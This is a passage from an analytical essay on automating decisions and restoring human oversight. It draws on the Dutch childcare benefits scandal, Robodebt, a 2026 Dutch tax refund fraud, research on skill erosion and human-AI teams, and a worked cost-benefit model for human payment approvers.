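The crackdown affected people who had little in common with the gangs. The Bulgarian scheme depended on false addresses, so better residence checks might have stopped it. The childcare allowance went to working parents, and disputes were usually about whether they could document their childcare payments.

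### What the risk model did

The tax authority used a risk-classification model to choose which childcare claims its staff should examine. The model learned from past claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It used information such as the applicant's income and family to score each new claim, giving higher scores to those that resembled the incorrect ones. A high score therefore predicted an error, which need not involve fraud.

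Nationality was one of the model's inputs. Bouwmeester says the model treated a second nationality as a sign of risk, while the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model recorded whether applicants were Dutch. These are different tests, since someone with a second nationality may well be Dutch. Either way, the model could rate one parent as more suspicious than another with an identical childcare record.

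The claims with the highest scores went to officials for manual review. Amnesty International's 2021 report on the scandal, *Xenophobic Machines*, found that these officials received no information about why the model had given a claim a high score. They could ask for contracts and receipts, but they didn't know whether the score was due to an implausible number of childcare hours or the applicant's nationality, so they couldn't tell parents what they needed to explain.

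A human was therefore in the loop, at least for the decision to pursue a claim. Officials could examine the claim itself but lacked the information to question the model's score, so their review was partly a formality.

### Where judgment was lost

The repayment rules would have constrained even an official who understood the score perfectly. Suppose a parent's childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the allowance covers €10,000. The parent has to pay the other €2,000 but can prove paying only €1,500. The tax authority would demand all €10,000 back. If it had treated the missing €500 as care the parent never bought, it would have asked for about €417.

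Parliament had passed the law without a hardship clause, which would have let officials make exceptions. The Council of State, the government's main legal adviser, had warned that leaving one out could lead to "grave injustices". The parliamentary investigation of 2020 called the law "tough as nails".

The courts' interpretation of the law was also an obstacle. For years, the country's highest court for such disputes, which is part of the Council of State, upheld full repayment. In October 2019 it ruled that the same law allowed a proportionate calculation. Officials and judges therefore had more discretion than they had used, and automation had not removed it.

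Group investigations were a third way in which officials failed to consider parents individually. When the new team suspected a childminding agency, officials could stop the allowances of families who used it before establishing what each had done. The national ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 such families in 2017 and found it disproportionately harsh. Staff chose these families because of the agency they used, so a better risk model would not have protected them.

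Bouwmeester overstates the model's role by attributing the 26,000 cases to a policy "based on a risk-detection algorithm". The figure counts parents whom the authority wrongly labeled as fraudsters, some of whom it identified through group investigations. The model helped officials choose whom to look at, but the repayment rules were the main reason a small mistake could lead to financial ruin. Explaining each score to officials would have been worthwhile, but the parent with €500 of missing receipts would still have owed €10,000.

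### How much the broadcasts explain

Much of this was in place before anyone had heard of the Bulgarian fraud.

| Part of the enforcement | Before April 2013? | Likely effect of the broadcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Law without a hardship clause | Yes, since the mid-2000s | None on its origin |
| Sharper focus on fraud and repayment | Yes, by 2010 | Made it stronger |
| Wrongful accusations | Yes, from 2012 | Probably more of them |
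| Risk-classification model | In use from 2013, with planning probably earlier | Unclear |
| Special team for group investigations | No | Created it |

The entry for the model is partly an inference. Such a model needs many past claims that officials have already judged, so the tax authority is unlikely to have conceived and built one in the weeks after a television program. The scandal could still have affected how widely officials used it.

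*Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry that held 40 public hearings, is the most thorough official account of the causes. It blames the cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts. Some of the errors it found in laws and regulations had existed for almost two decades and had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes.

The inquiry also criticizes "business cases", in which the government expected enforcement to bring in money. Agencies had to make deep cuts, and the money they recovered from wrongly paid benefits gave them an incentive to look for fraud even where there was none. Full repayment made this incentive especially dangerous, because a team that had to justify its budget could recover €10,000 from a parent who was missing €500 of receipts, even if the parent had made an honest mistake.

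MPs and journalists "played a driving role" in the push for a tough fraud policy, according to the House of Representatives inquiry. The 2013 broadcasts and the debates that followed were a prominent example of this pressure, so counting the pressure and the shock as separate causes would exaggerate the effect of each.

Drimble's *Eerenberg wil nog steeds geen aangifte doen om datakluis* (2026) reports that tens of millions of documents about the scandal never reached the inquiry committee. In September, the current state secretary, Eelco Eerenberg, declined to file a criminal complaint against officials while it was unclear whether anyone had deliberately withheld documents, according to Nieuws.nl's *Eerenberg* (2026). Two investigations are under way and could still change the account of who knew what.

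Similar failures elsewhere also suggest that the Netherlands could have mistreated benefit recipients even without the Bulgarian fraud. Bouwmeester describes how Michigan's automated system for unemployment benefits, MiDAS, produced 34,000 false accusations of fraud. A strong focus on preventing fraud and weak outside scrutiny seem to have been enough to cause the failure in Michigan. In Norway, officials misapplied European law for years, which led to at least 2,400 wrongful repayment demands and 80 wrongful convictions.

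The shock can explain only the escalation of 2013, the creation of the special team and some of the choice of suspects. A later government review of spreadsheets made by tax staff found 14 based on nationality, 10 of which listed Bulgarians. Staff had a real Bulgarian scheme to investigate, but listing people by nationality is a poor way to find its members. Without the broadcasts, there would probably still have been a childcare benefits scandal with fewer victims, though nobody has estimated how many fewer.

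### Robodebt

Australia removed more human checking than the Netherlands did, although no single incident prompted the change. In 2015 the government introduced an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to recover more overpaid benefits, and expected to save more than A$1 billion.

The system compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their tax returns. Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax data often gave only an annual total. The system could fill the gap by dividing that total by 26, which assumed that the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

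Suppose a student works for the first half of the year and earns A$26,000, then loses the job and claims A$500 a fortnight for the second half. The student truthfully reports no income while on benefits. Averaging the earnings over the year gives an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the student earned nothing. If that income is high enough to end the entitlement, the system calculates a debt of A$6,500, although the student owes nothing.

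Before Robodebt, staff investigated when tax data didn't match benefit records, for example by asking an employer for payroll records. They examined about 20,000 cases a year. Robodebt sent as many as 20,000 notices a week and left it to recipients to find old payslips and prove the calculation wrong. If they didn't, their debt could be calculated from their average income.

According to Bouwmeester, about 470,000 people faced wrongful debt collection. The scheme continued until 2020 despite early warnings. In late 2019, the government conceded in court that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone.

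A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the scheme's method of averaging income did not fit the law, but the proposal that ministers approved did not make the problem clear. The commission also found that welfare fraud was tiny, although politicians had talked about it a great deal. It linked the scheme to at least two suicides.

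The agency removed its investigators to save money, since they were the expensive part of the process, but this doesn't fully explain why it averaged recipients' income. Human involvement protected recipients when a person obtained their actual fortnightly figures. An official told to apply the same average would have produced the same false debt, and later versions of Robodebt continued to use averaging while giving recipients more help from staff.

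Robodebt came closer to full automation than the Dutch system, even though only the Dutch authority had just been through a fraud scandal. Two countries are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that an organization can remove human checks to meet a budget target even without a shock.

### The fraud of 2026

In May 2026, Dutch newspapers and politicians again associated a fraud with Bulgarians. Since November 2025, the tax authority had received a growing number of income tax claims that used invented wages or large deductions to seek a refund. Some claims covered years in which the applicant's citizen service number did not yet exist.

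A bank noticed about 900 new accounts that received only tax refunds, which someone then moved or withdrew almost at once. These accounts had received at least €6.7 million. By early April the bank had frozen about €2.3 million, and the other €4.4 million was probably lost, according to *Aanvragen in de inkomensheffing met onregelmatigheden* (2026), a letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Financiën.

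Municipalities had seen groups of Bulgarians applying for DigiD, the login for Dutch government services. Middlemen brought them to the counter and apparently paid them. The applicants showed physical identity documents and reportedly did not know what a DigiD was for. Dozens of them then logged in from the same device. Checking their faces against their passports would not have stopped this, because they were apparently using their own passports.

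The political reaction resembled that of 2013. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch tax office to tighten checks after €6.7m DigiD fraud* (2026) compared the two cases. Van Dijck (2026), in *Motie van het lid Tony van Dijck*, asked the government to prioritize tackling every form of tax and benefit fraud because Bulgarians had "again" cheated the tax authority. Parliament adopted the motion.

The tax authority behaved differently this time. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Aangepaste TK brief aanvragen IH met onregelmatigheden* (2026), a set of internal memos, made compliance with privacy law a condition of the investigation and warned against harming honest taxpayers. Eerenberg wanted to name the countries the claims came from if officials could be certain of them. Officials replied that they could not yet be certain and left the countries out of the draft. The ministry intended to publish the memos, which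 gave officials a reason to sound careful, but their actions mostly match what they wrote.

Neither the tax authority nor Logius, the agency that runs DigiD, used nationality in its analysis. Logius sampled the applications made at these counters and looked at how people used their logins. The tax authority compared about 400 of the resulting citizen service numbers with the suspicious claims and found a large overlap. Bulgarians still appeared in the letter to parliament because the municipalities had reported them.

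These safeguards delayed the analysis by less than four weeks. On April 23, officials wrote that they could not analyze Logius's data until they had set up a formal process for receiving it, and they had made the comparison by May 18. The bank had already frozen its accounts by then, though a faster analysis might have stopped other payments.

The tax authority can also send an applicant a letter with questions before it decides on a suspicious claim, and anyone it refuses can object. At first, the authority blocked payments to the accounts involved, which mistakenly also stopped any allowances the same people were due. *Stand-van-zakenbrief Bijlage 1* (2026), an update to parliament, reports that by September the authority had separated refunds from allowances, so a block on a tax refund no longer stops an allowance.

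By then the authority had refused about 2,000 claims and held 20,000 returns for investigation, worth about €95 million. If most of the held returns prove to be false, the €6.7 million that caused the outcry was only a small part of the problem, and the alarm was justified. But if one in ten is honest, 2,000 people are waiting for refunds of roughly €4,750 each, the average value of a held return. A delayed refund is easier to put right than a demand for €10,000, if someone examines the return soon. The update gives no figures on how long people wait or how many returns officials have cleared.

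The earlier scandal may also have left the authority with too few checks. Eerenberg (2026), in *Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Nieuwe Bulgarenfraude nog groter dan gedacht’*, denies that officials are afraid to act against fraud, but acknowledges that after the authority shut down its fraud blacklist, it stopped processing reports of possible noncompliance for a long time, and intensive checks on allowances also stopped. The Belastingdienst's *Bijlage 8* (2026) adds that legal and privacy safeguards make some supervision harder. Nobody has shown that any of this helped the new fraudsters. The tax authority spotted the pattern itself and started a project on it in January, before it received signals from the bank and Logius.

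In response to the scandal, the tax authority has sent more claims to people for review, but software still chooses which ones. The tax authority handles most applications automatically and is tightening the rules that select the rest for manual review. In August 2025 the data protection authority found that more than half of these selection tools relied on general experience or had too little documentation to justify their criteria. The tax authority also did not regularly check whether the tools discriminated. It now plans to test 40 tools in 2026 and the rest by the end of 2027. None of the tests so far has led to a change, which could mean that the tools are sound or that the tests are too lenient. The data protection authority is rechecking every test completed this year.

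On November 11, the regulator published its assessment of the tax authority's data protection from 2024 to mid-2026. Eerenberg's letter to parliament, *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026), called the assessment sharp and clear. According to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026), the authority failed on ten of twelve points. More than five years after a cabinet resigned over the childcare scandal, it still could not demonstrate "meaningful human intervention" where algorithms contribute to decisions. That finding covers the whole organization, so it doesn't establish that officials are neglecting the 20,000 held returns.

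## Whether human oversight returns after the shock

A company that automates payment approvals in an emergency may find it as hard to restore meaningful human oversight as the Dutch tax authority has, even if everyone assumed the change was temporary.

### Why doing nothing keeps the emergency arrangement

Suppose the company that lost $400,000 lets software approve its payments and moves its approvers to other jobs. The approvers cost $80,000 a year, and once every four years on average they would have stopped a $400,000 fraud that the software misses. Removing them therefore costs the company an average of $20,000 a year. But if these frauds arrive at random, the chance of none in the first two years is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. After two years, the board will probably see $160,000 of savings and no such fraud, and conclude that it was right to remove the approvers.

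By then the budget has no money for approvers, so anyone who wants them back has to request new funding. The savings that Australia's government expected from Robodebt may similarly have helped keep the scheme going, though embarrassment may have mattered as much.

The people who approved the system's actions may also have left. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that firms that replace people with AI can maintain output while losing the ability to recover when something breaks. It calls the result "capability debt" because the firm borrows against what its staff will understand later.

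Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, describes what remains after an organization withdraws an AI system. "Capability debris" is the loss of human judgment and expertise, and the test for it is whether staff could do the old task competently today without the system. "Accountability debris" is responsibility that nobody owns, and the test is whether the organization can name the person in charge of repairing the damage. Frimpong admits that organizations have good reason not to name anyone, since a written record of who was responsible could be used against them. He expects most to name someone only if regulators or large customers insist. The account is largely conceptual. One of its two examples is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, and Frimpong acknowledges that nobody has documented how the tool affected recruiters' judgment afterward.

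### Skills that nobody uses

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the underlying problem, mainly in industrial plants. Designers automated a task because they thought the operator unreliable, then expected the same operator to take over when the automation failed. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they have less. Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire the same skills.

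Research since then mostly supports this. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), people lose cognitive skills and skills that require accuracy faster than physical ones. Airline pilots who rely on automation retain their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. The evidence closest to human oversight comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy. After AI assistance was introduced in other parts of their work, doctors detected less in procedures without AI. The study compared two periods, so it can't rule out other causes, such as a change in patients or workload.

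Approving payments is mostly cognitive work. A manager who returns to it after two years away may remember which button rejects a payment but not what a normal invoice from each supplier looks like.

### Accountants without their software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is a case study of a company that found out by accident how much its staff had forgotten. The company did accounting for other businesses, and in 2008 it adopted software to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. This work is difficult because tax and accounting rules treat depreciation (an asset's loss of value over time) differently, and someone has to track the difference. The software tracked it automatically and produced a finished tax report.

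The accountants remained legally responsible for these reports but began to submit them without checking, so their oversight became nominal. When the tax office asked a question, one accountant pasted in the software's answer. They seldom looked at the software's explanations of its calculations, and it worked so well that nobody saw a reason to worry. The company sent one accountant to outside training and relied on that person to keep the others up to date.

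In 2015 managers replaced the software with a general accounting system to have a single platform. They didn't realize how much the old software had been doing, and the accountant with the training left soon afterward. For months nobody recorded the depreciation differences, because the accountants didn't know they had to. They discovered the problem when clients and the tax office asked why the figures didn't match, and the company had to call in the software vendor's consultants to correct the reports.

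The accountants' skills were clearly improving by mid-2017. They had studied the tax rules, worked backward from old files to see how the software reached its results, and written manuals. Managers had also made training compulsory. In an earlier report on the same case, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues note that one accountant had never done the work without the software and so had no old skills to recover, a problem Bainbridge had feared.

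This case covers a single company, and the earlier report found only three people there who had used both systems. No shock led the company to automate, and its managers did not remove the software to restore human oversight. But the case gives some idea of how long recovery can take even when most of the staff remain. The accountants also pleaded for the automation to return, so a company can't assume that its former reviewers want their old task back.

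### What a recession and a pandemic left behind

There seems to be no large study of whether organizations restored human oversight after a shock. Labor economists have used job advertisements and investment surveys to study how long other changes last.

Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, examined nearly 100 million American online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015. The share that specified a level of education rose from 34% to an average of 57%, but that could partly reflect changes in which firms advertised online. Hershbein and Kahn therefore compared how advertisements had changed since 2007 in metropolitan areas where they predicted the recession of 2007 to 2009 would be severe (the 90th percentile) and less severe (the 10th). They based these predictions on each area's earlier mix of industries and each industry's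 national job losses.

Job advertisements in the hard-hit areas became about 5 percentage points, or 16%, more likely to require education and experience than those in the less affected areas. For cognitive and computer skills, the difference was 2 to 3 points. Most of the increase remained at the end of 2015, although unemployment in the two groups of areas had converged years earlier. Firms that invested more in computers and other equipment were also more likely to raise their requirements.

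Dutta (2018), in *Did the Great Recession Increase Skill Requirements?*, reports that Hershbein and Kahn favor the explanation that the recession closed less productive firms and left those that used more technology. If so, part of the change lasted because the firms that worked the old way no longer existed. Higher requirements can still fall eventually. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that the share of job advertisements with no formal education requirement grew from 48% in 2019 to 52% at the start of 2024.

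*Firm-Level Technology Adoption in Times of Crisis* (Arntz, Böhm and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,003 German workplaces about technology that controls itself and needs little human intervention, and found that the yearly rate of investment in it halved during the pandemic. Firms that did invest gave priority to remote work and communication over automating their processes, and their plans for the next five years were no more ambitious than those of other firms. Many people had expected the pandemic to speed up automation, and the IMF's *What Pandemics Mean for Robots and Inequality* (2021), which examined the use of industrial robots after SARS, H1N1 influenza, MERS and Ebola, concluded that concerns about faster automation were justified. Of all these studies, the German survey comes closest to measuring the removal of people from a process, and it is evidence against the idea that a crisis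 generally accelerates that removal.

Many changes to jobs during the pandemic also faded. *Do Economic Crises Reshape the Skill Content of Jobs?* (Benner, Heuer and colleagues, 2025) uses 11 million German job advertisements to compare jobs within the same firm that differed in how easily people could do them from home. Most changes in the skills firms asked for disappeared within one to three years. But in mid-2024 firms still wanted more skill in working with other people, especially in industries that already had good communication technology.

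Working from home also lasted, which *A new equilibrium* (2025) attributes to how employers and employees responded to the lockdowns. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) found that firms that hired more remote staff in 2021 and 2022 later adopted more generative AI, apparently because remote work had already led them to invest in the data systems, cloud access and security that AI requires. An emergency measure that removes no human checks can therefore still make later automation cheaper.

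All of this research measures work and investment rather than oversight. A firm can demand more education and still keep every approver, and approvers can stop checking even if the firm invests in nothing. The findings still suggest that a change is more likely to last if the firm has paid for equipment or its staff have come to prefer the new arrangement.

### Two people in the cockpit

Human checks that an organization adds after a shock can also lapse. On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Three days later, the European Union's aviation safety agency recommended that airlines keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times. If one pilot left to use the toilet, a flight attendant could take that pilot's place. An attendant who did not understand the instruments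 might still help by opening the door for the captain.

In July 2015 a task force led by the agency supported the rule but asked for an evaluation after a year. The agency relaxed its recommendation in 2016 and let airlines decide after assessing the risks. In April 2017 Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines announced that they would drop the rule, saying it had not made flying safer. Critics, including pilots' unions, argued that the rule created a new danger because the cockpit door was open for longer and more people had access to the cockpit. Airlines had reinforced those doors after September 11 to keep hijackers out.

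With the crash still in mind, the airlines weighed the danger of a pilot who intends to crash against the danger of opening the cockpit door. Both are so rare that it is hard to say which is greater. But pilots leave the cockpit on a great many flights, so even a tiny risk each time the door opens could outweigh the benefit of stopping such a pilot.

Organizations do forget in other cases. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), a study of the pharmaceutical industry by Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler, argues that a serious error makes a company concentrate on safety, but its attention gradually drifts back to other goals, such as efficiency and innovation, until the next serious error. *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's study of organizations that launch rockets, is somewhat more encouraging. It found that lessons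 from failures fade more slowly than lessons from successes.

A company that adds a second approver after a fraud may drop the role a few years later, when the staff who remember the fraud have moved on. Managers can't tell from a quiet period whether the second approver deterred criminals or was never needed. Added human checks may also be easier to reverse than automation, because a company can stop using a second approver overnight but may need two years to retrain one after automating the job.

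### What makes a return more likely

The known cases are too few to test statistically, but they suggest four features that make human oversight easier to restore. The first is an end date, or at least a commitment to review the change, because someone then has to argue for keeping the emergency arrangement. YouTube had called its automation temporary and was bringing reviewers back within about six months. The cockpit rule added a check rather than removing one, but it too came up for review after the task force asked for an evaluation.

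YouTube also still had reviewers to bring back. The accounting company had kept most of its accountants, but they had lost their skills, so retained staff need practice too. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator if managers dismissed that idea. A company could have its former approvers judge some payments each week before seeing the software's decision.

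A visible count of errors gives managers a reason to reconsider. YouTube could count the removals it reversed on appeal, but the company with two quiet years has no record of how many bad payments its software lets through. It could start one by having someone check a random sample of the payments the software approves.

The accounting company learned of its mistakes because clients and the tax office could complain and expect an answer. Robodebt's recipients had less power, and the government conceded only when it faced a court case. Even where complaining is easy, complaints reveal some errors much sooner than others. A supplier will probably call within days if the software blocks its payment, but a criminal won't report a payment that the software should have blocked.

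## Testing the decision against a careful risk analysis

The company that lost $400,000 can tell whether its approvers are worth keeping by comparing the fraud they stop with what they cost. The payments department can estimate most of the figures this requires from its own records.

### What a human check is worth

Criminals make *A* attempts a year to defraud the company, and its software stops a share *m* of them. Managers then stop a share *h* of the frauds that get past the software, each of which would have cost the company *L*. They check *N* payments a year at a cost of *c* each. The yearly value of their check is

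**A(1 − m)hL − cN**

The first term is the fraud the managers prevent and the second is what they cost. Frauds the software catches don't count toward the first term, because the company would have avoided them without the managers.

In the invented example below, managers check all 10,000 of a company's payments at $30 per check, the average fraud costs $200,000, and the software stops 80% of fraud attempts.

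| Attempts a year | Share of the rest that managers stop | Fraud prevented | Cost of checks | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | $140,000 | $300,000 | −$160,000 |
| 15 | 70% | $420,000 | $300,000 | +$120,000 |
| 15 | 20% | $120,000 | $300,000 | −$180,000 |

At five attempts a year, the check costs more than twice what it saves. At 15 attempts, the same managers save more than they cost, so a shock that reveals a surge in fraud can strengthen the case for keeping the check even while discrediting it. In the last row, deepfakes fool most managers, and the check loses money again. At 15 attempts, managers have to stop half of the frauds that the software misses to justify their cost, since $300,000 / (15 × 0.2 × $200,000) = 0.5.

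A board therefore has to estimate how far the fraud should change both *A* and *h*. The base rate limits how far one incident should raise *A*. One incident is also weak evidence about *h*, because even managers who stop 70% of frauds miss the other 30%. A single miss is only 2.7 times as likely from managers who stop 20% as from managers who stop 70% (0.8 / 0.3). If the managers also stopped three similar attempts that year, their whole record is about 16 times as likely if they stop 70% of frauds as if they stop 20%. By not mentioning those attempts, the head of payments withheld the most useful evidence available to the board.

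### Delay, mistakes and rescued payments

Managers also delay payments, make mistakes and correct some of the software's. A fuller formula is

**A(1 − m)hL + RW − AmuL − (c + d)N − FK**

*R* is the number of genuine payments that the software blocks and managers release, and each of these releases saves *W*. The managers also release a share *u* of the frauds that the software blocks. Delay costs *d* per check, and managers reject *F* genuine payments at a cost of *K* each.

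At the company with 15 attempts, managers stop 70% of what the software misses. If they also rescue 80 genuine payments worth $1,000 each, release 2% of blocked frauds, cause delays costing $2 per payment and wrongly reject 50 payments at $400 each, the check is worth $112,000. This is close to the original $120,000 because the added gains and losses nearly cancel out.

They stop cancelling out if managers are easily persuaded to release a payment. At *u* = 10%, managers release 1.2 blocked frauds a year, which costs $240,000 and lowers the value of the check to −$80,000. A criminal whose transfer the software has blocked has a strong incentive to phone a manager about it, so the company should make it harder to release a blocked payment than to stop one.

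All these figures are averages. If a single $200,000 loss would bankrupt a company, it has good reason to pay for a check that costs more than it saves on average, much as people buy insurance.

### Checking fewer payments in a better way

Managers can check only the riskiest payments. Suppose the riskiest tenth contains 60% of the frauds that the software misses, and managers stop 70% of the frauds they see. At 15 attempts, checking that tenth would cost $30,000 and prevent $252,000 of fraud. The other 9,000 checks would cost $270,000 and prevent only $168,000. At five attempts, checking the riskiest tenth would still save a net $54,000 a year, while checking everything would lose $160,000.

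The 60% depends on how the payments are chosen. If the software chooses them by its own risk score, a fraud it missed may also rank as safe. A simple rule, such as checking every large transfer to a new bank account, avoids this problem, though criminals who learn the rule will try to stay below the limit.

The company can also replace visual recognition with a call to a number already on file. The next table assumes 15 attempts and deepfakes that cut recognition to 20%. Call-backs stop 80% of attempts and cost $45 each.

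| Check | Fraud prevented | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, all payments | $120,000 | $300,000 | −$180,000 |
| Recognition, riskiest tenth | $72,000 | $30,000 | +$42,000 |
| Call-back, all payments | $480,000 | $450,000 | +$30,000 |
| Call-back, riskiest tenth | $288,000 | $45,000 | +$243,000 |

A board that compares only the first row with full automation will choose automation, although it would do better to keep its managers and change what they do.

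The input *h* is the easiest to get wrong, because it covers only the frauds that the software misses. Suppose that out of 100 frauds, the software catches 80 and managers working alone would catch 70. The managers' 70% score is compatible with any *h* from 0 to 1, depending on which frauds they catch. If their mistakes are unrelated to the software's, they will catch 14 of the 20 that it misses, and *h* is 0.7. But if the same well-made invoices fool both, managers might catch 65 of the software's 80 and only five of the other 20. Then *h* is 0.25, and checking all payments at 15 attempts loses $150,000 a year.

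People seem to overlook this overlap. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, partly because the radiologists treated the predictions as independent of their own judgments. To measure *h* properly, a company has to test its managers on frauds that its software missed.

### What experiments show about people working with AI

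*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

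Combining people with AI produced better results than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and the combination 69%. On the birds, people alone were 81% accurate and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

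Newer evidence suggests that the loss is not limited to older AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35). By contrast, the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction in its studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes.

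The second figure is based on 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies and reach the same conclusion.

Combinations of people and AI did better in the 2026 analysis when each handled different parts of a task, but that analysis was exploratory, and other features of the experiments could explain the result. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed the 2024 data and found signs that people work better with AI when they get explanations and learn how their decisions turned out. Payment managers often don't learn the outcome, because a fraud may be discovered weeks after they approved the payment, so telling them would be a cheap improvement.

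These findings are a serious objection to asking a manager to review every decision made by a better machine, but they are weaker evidence against the call-back because of the experiments' design. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision and could replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Managers who can stop a payment but can't release a blocked one can't reduce the number of frauds caught, although they will stop some genuine payments. Accuracy also counts a late invoice and a stolen $200,000 as equal mistakes, although no company would consider them equal.

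Green (2021) makes a broader criticism after surveying 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. The policies expect people to do things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. They also give false reassurance, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and for vendors and agencies to avoid responsibility for the harm. The Dutch review process, in which officials checked high-risk claims without knowing the reason for the score, is a good example.

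Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification before the agency could go ahead. This would slow down useful systems along with harmful ones. A company has no public to consult, but its board can demand the same evidence, starting with a measured *h*. A low *h* is a reason to redesign the check or restrict the software, but Green's argument does not support letting the software act alone.

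### An automatic system that saves pilots

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. DefenceTalk reports 34 such crashes of US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the aircraft upright, puts it into a climb and returns control to the pilot.

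Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who passed out in a turn of more than 8 G. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet, and the student was less than four seconds from death when the system pulled the jet up.

Engineers had a working version by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the program on the basis of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed that analysis and found that it "did not have denominators". It counted accidents without the hours flown, so nobody could calculate a rate. When Mapes added flying hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all. He estimated that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 in aircraft. Testing ended in 2010 after 1,670 automatic climbs without a failure.

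Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organizations helped develop the system and have an interest in its success. But when a recording shows a jet diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot, it is unusually clear what would have happened without the system, even if one or two of the pilots might have recovered in time. The system has already exceeded the Air Force's 2016 forecast that it would save ten lives over the remaining service of its F-16s. The US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

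Requiring approval here would make no sense, since *h* is zero for an unconscious pilot and waiting four seconds is fatal. An unnecessary climb usually does little harm, and a conscious pilot can override the system. Its designers' priorities were, in order, to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. As with positive train control, the person keeps operating the vehicle and the machine acts only at the last moment. A transfer to a new supplier has almost none of these features, because someone is available to check it and an hour's delay is rarely fatal.

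### Judging a past decision

Mapes could correct the Air Force's mistake because the accident reports and records of flying hours still existed. Most companies keep less complete records, and hindsight bias can mislead anyone who already knows how a decision turned out.

In the payment example, a company's first-year outcome can be a misleading guide to whether its decision was sound. At five attempts a year, a company that stops checking every payment saves $160,000 a year on average. But its managers would have stopped an average of 0.7 frauds a year, so about half of the companies that make this sound decision will have at least one such fraud in the first year (1 − e^(−0.7)) and appear to have made a terrible choice. At 15 attempts a year, dropping the check is a mistake, but about 12% of the companies that drop it will have no such fraud in the first year (e^(−2.1)).

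A fair reviewer works from documents that predate the decision, estimates the inputs as managers could have that day, and recalculates the value of the human check. Ideally, the reviewer doesn't know what happened after the decision. Companies can make this review much easier by writing down their estimates when they decide, along with the result that would change their minds.

Regression to the mean is harder to notice. A more ordinary year tends to follow an unusually bad one, whatever anyone does in between. Imagine 1,000 companies that each suffer an average of one fraud a year, at random. In any year, about 80 will have three or more, averaging 3.3 each. These companies are the most likely to hold an emergency meeting and buy something in response. The next year they will average one fraud again, so whatever they bought will seem to have cut fraud by 70%, even if it did nothing.

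This makes any response to a shock look more effective than it is, whether the organization replaced the managers with software, added a second approver, ran a training course or dismissed the employee who clicked "approve".

Comparing companies that automated with companies that had an equally bad year and changed nothing helps separate the effect of automation from the return to normal. If fraud fell from 3.3 to 1.0 at the companies that changed nothing and from 3.3 to 1.2 at those that automated, automation probably increased fraud slightly, even though fraud fell by almost two-thirds after it. The groups may also differ in other ways, such as when a company that automates has a larger budget or a new finance chief. Fraud may also take longer to discover once nobody examines the payments, which would make the automated companies look better than they are.

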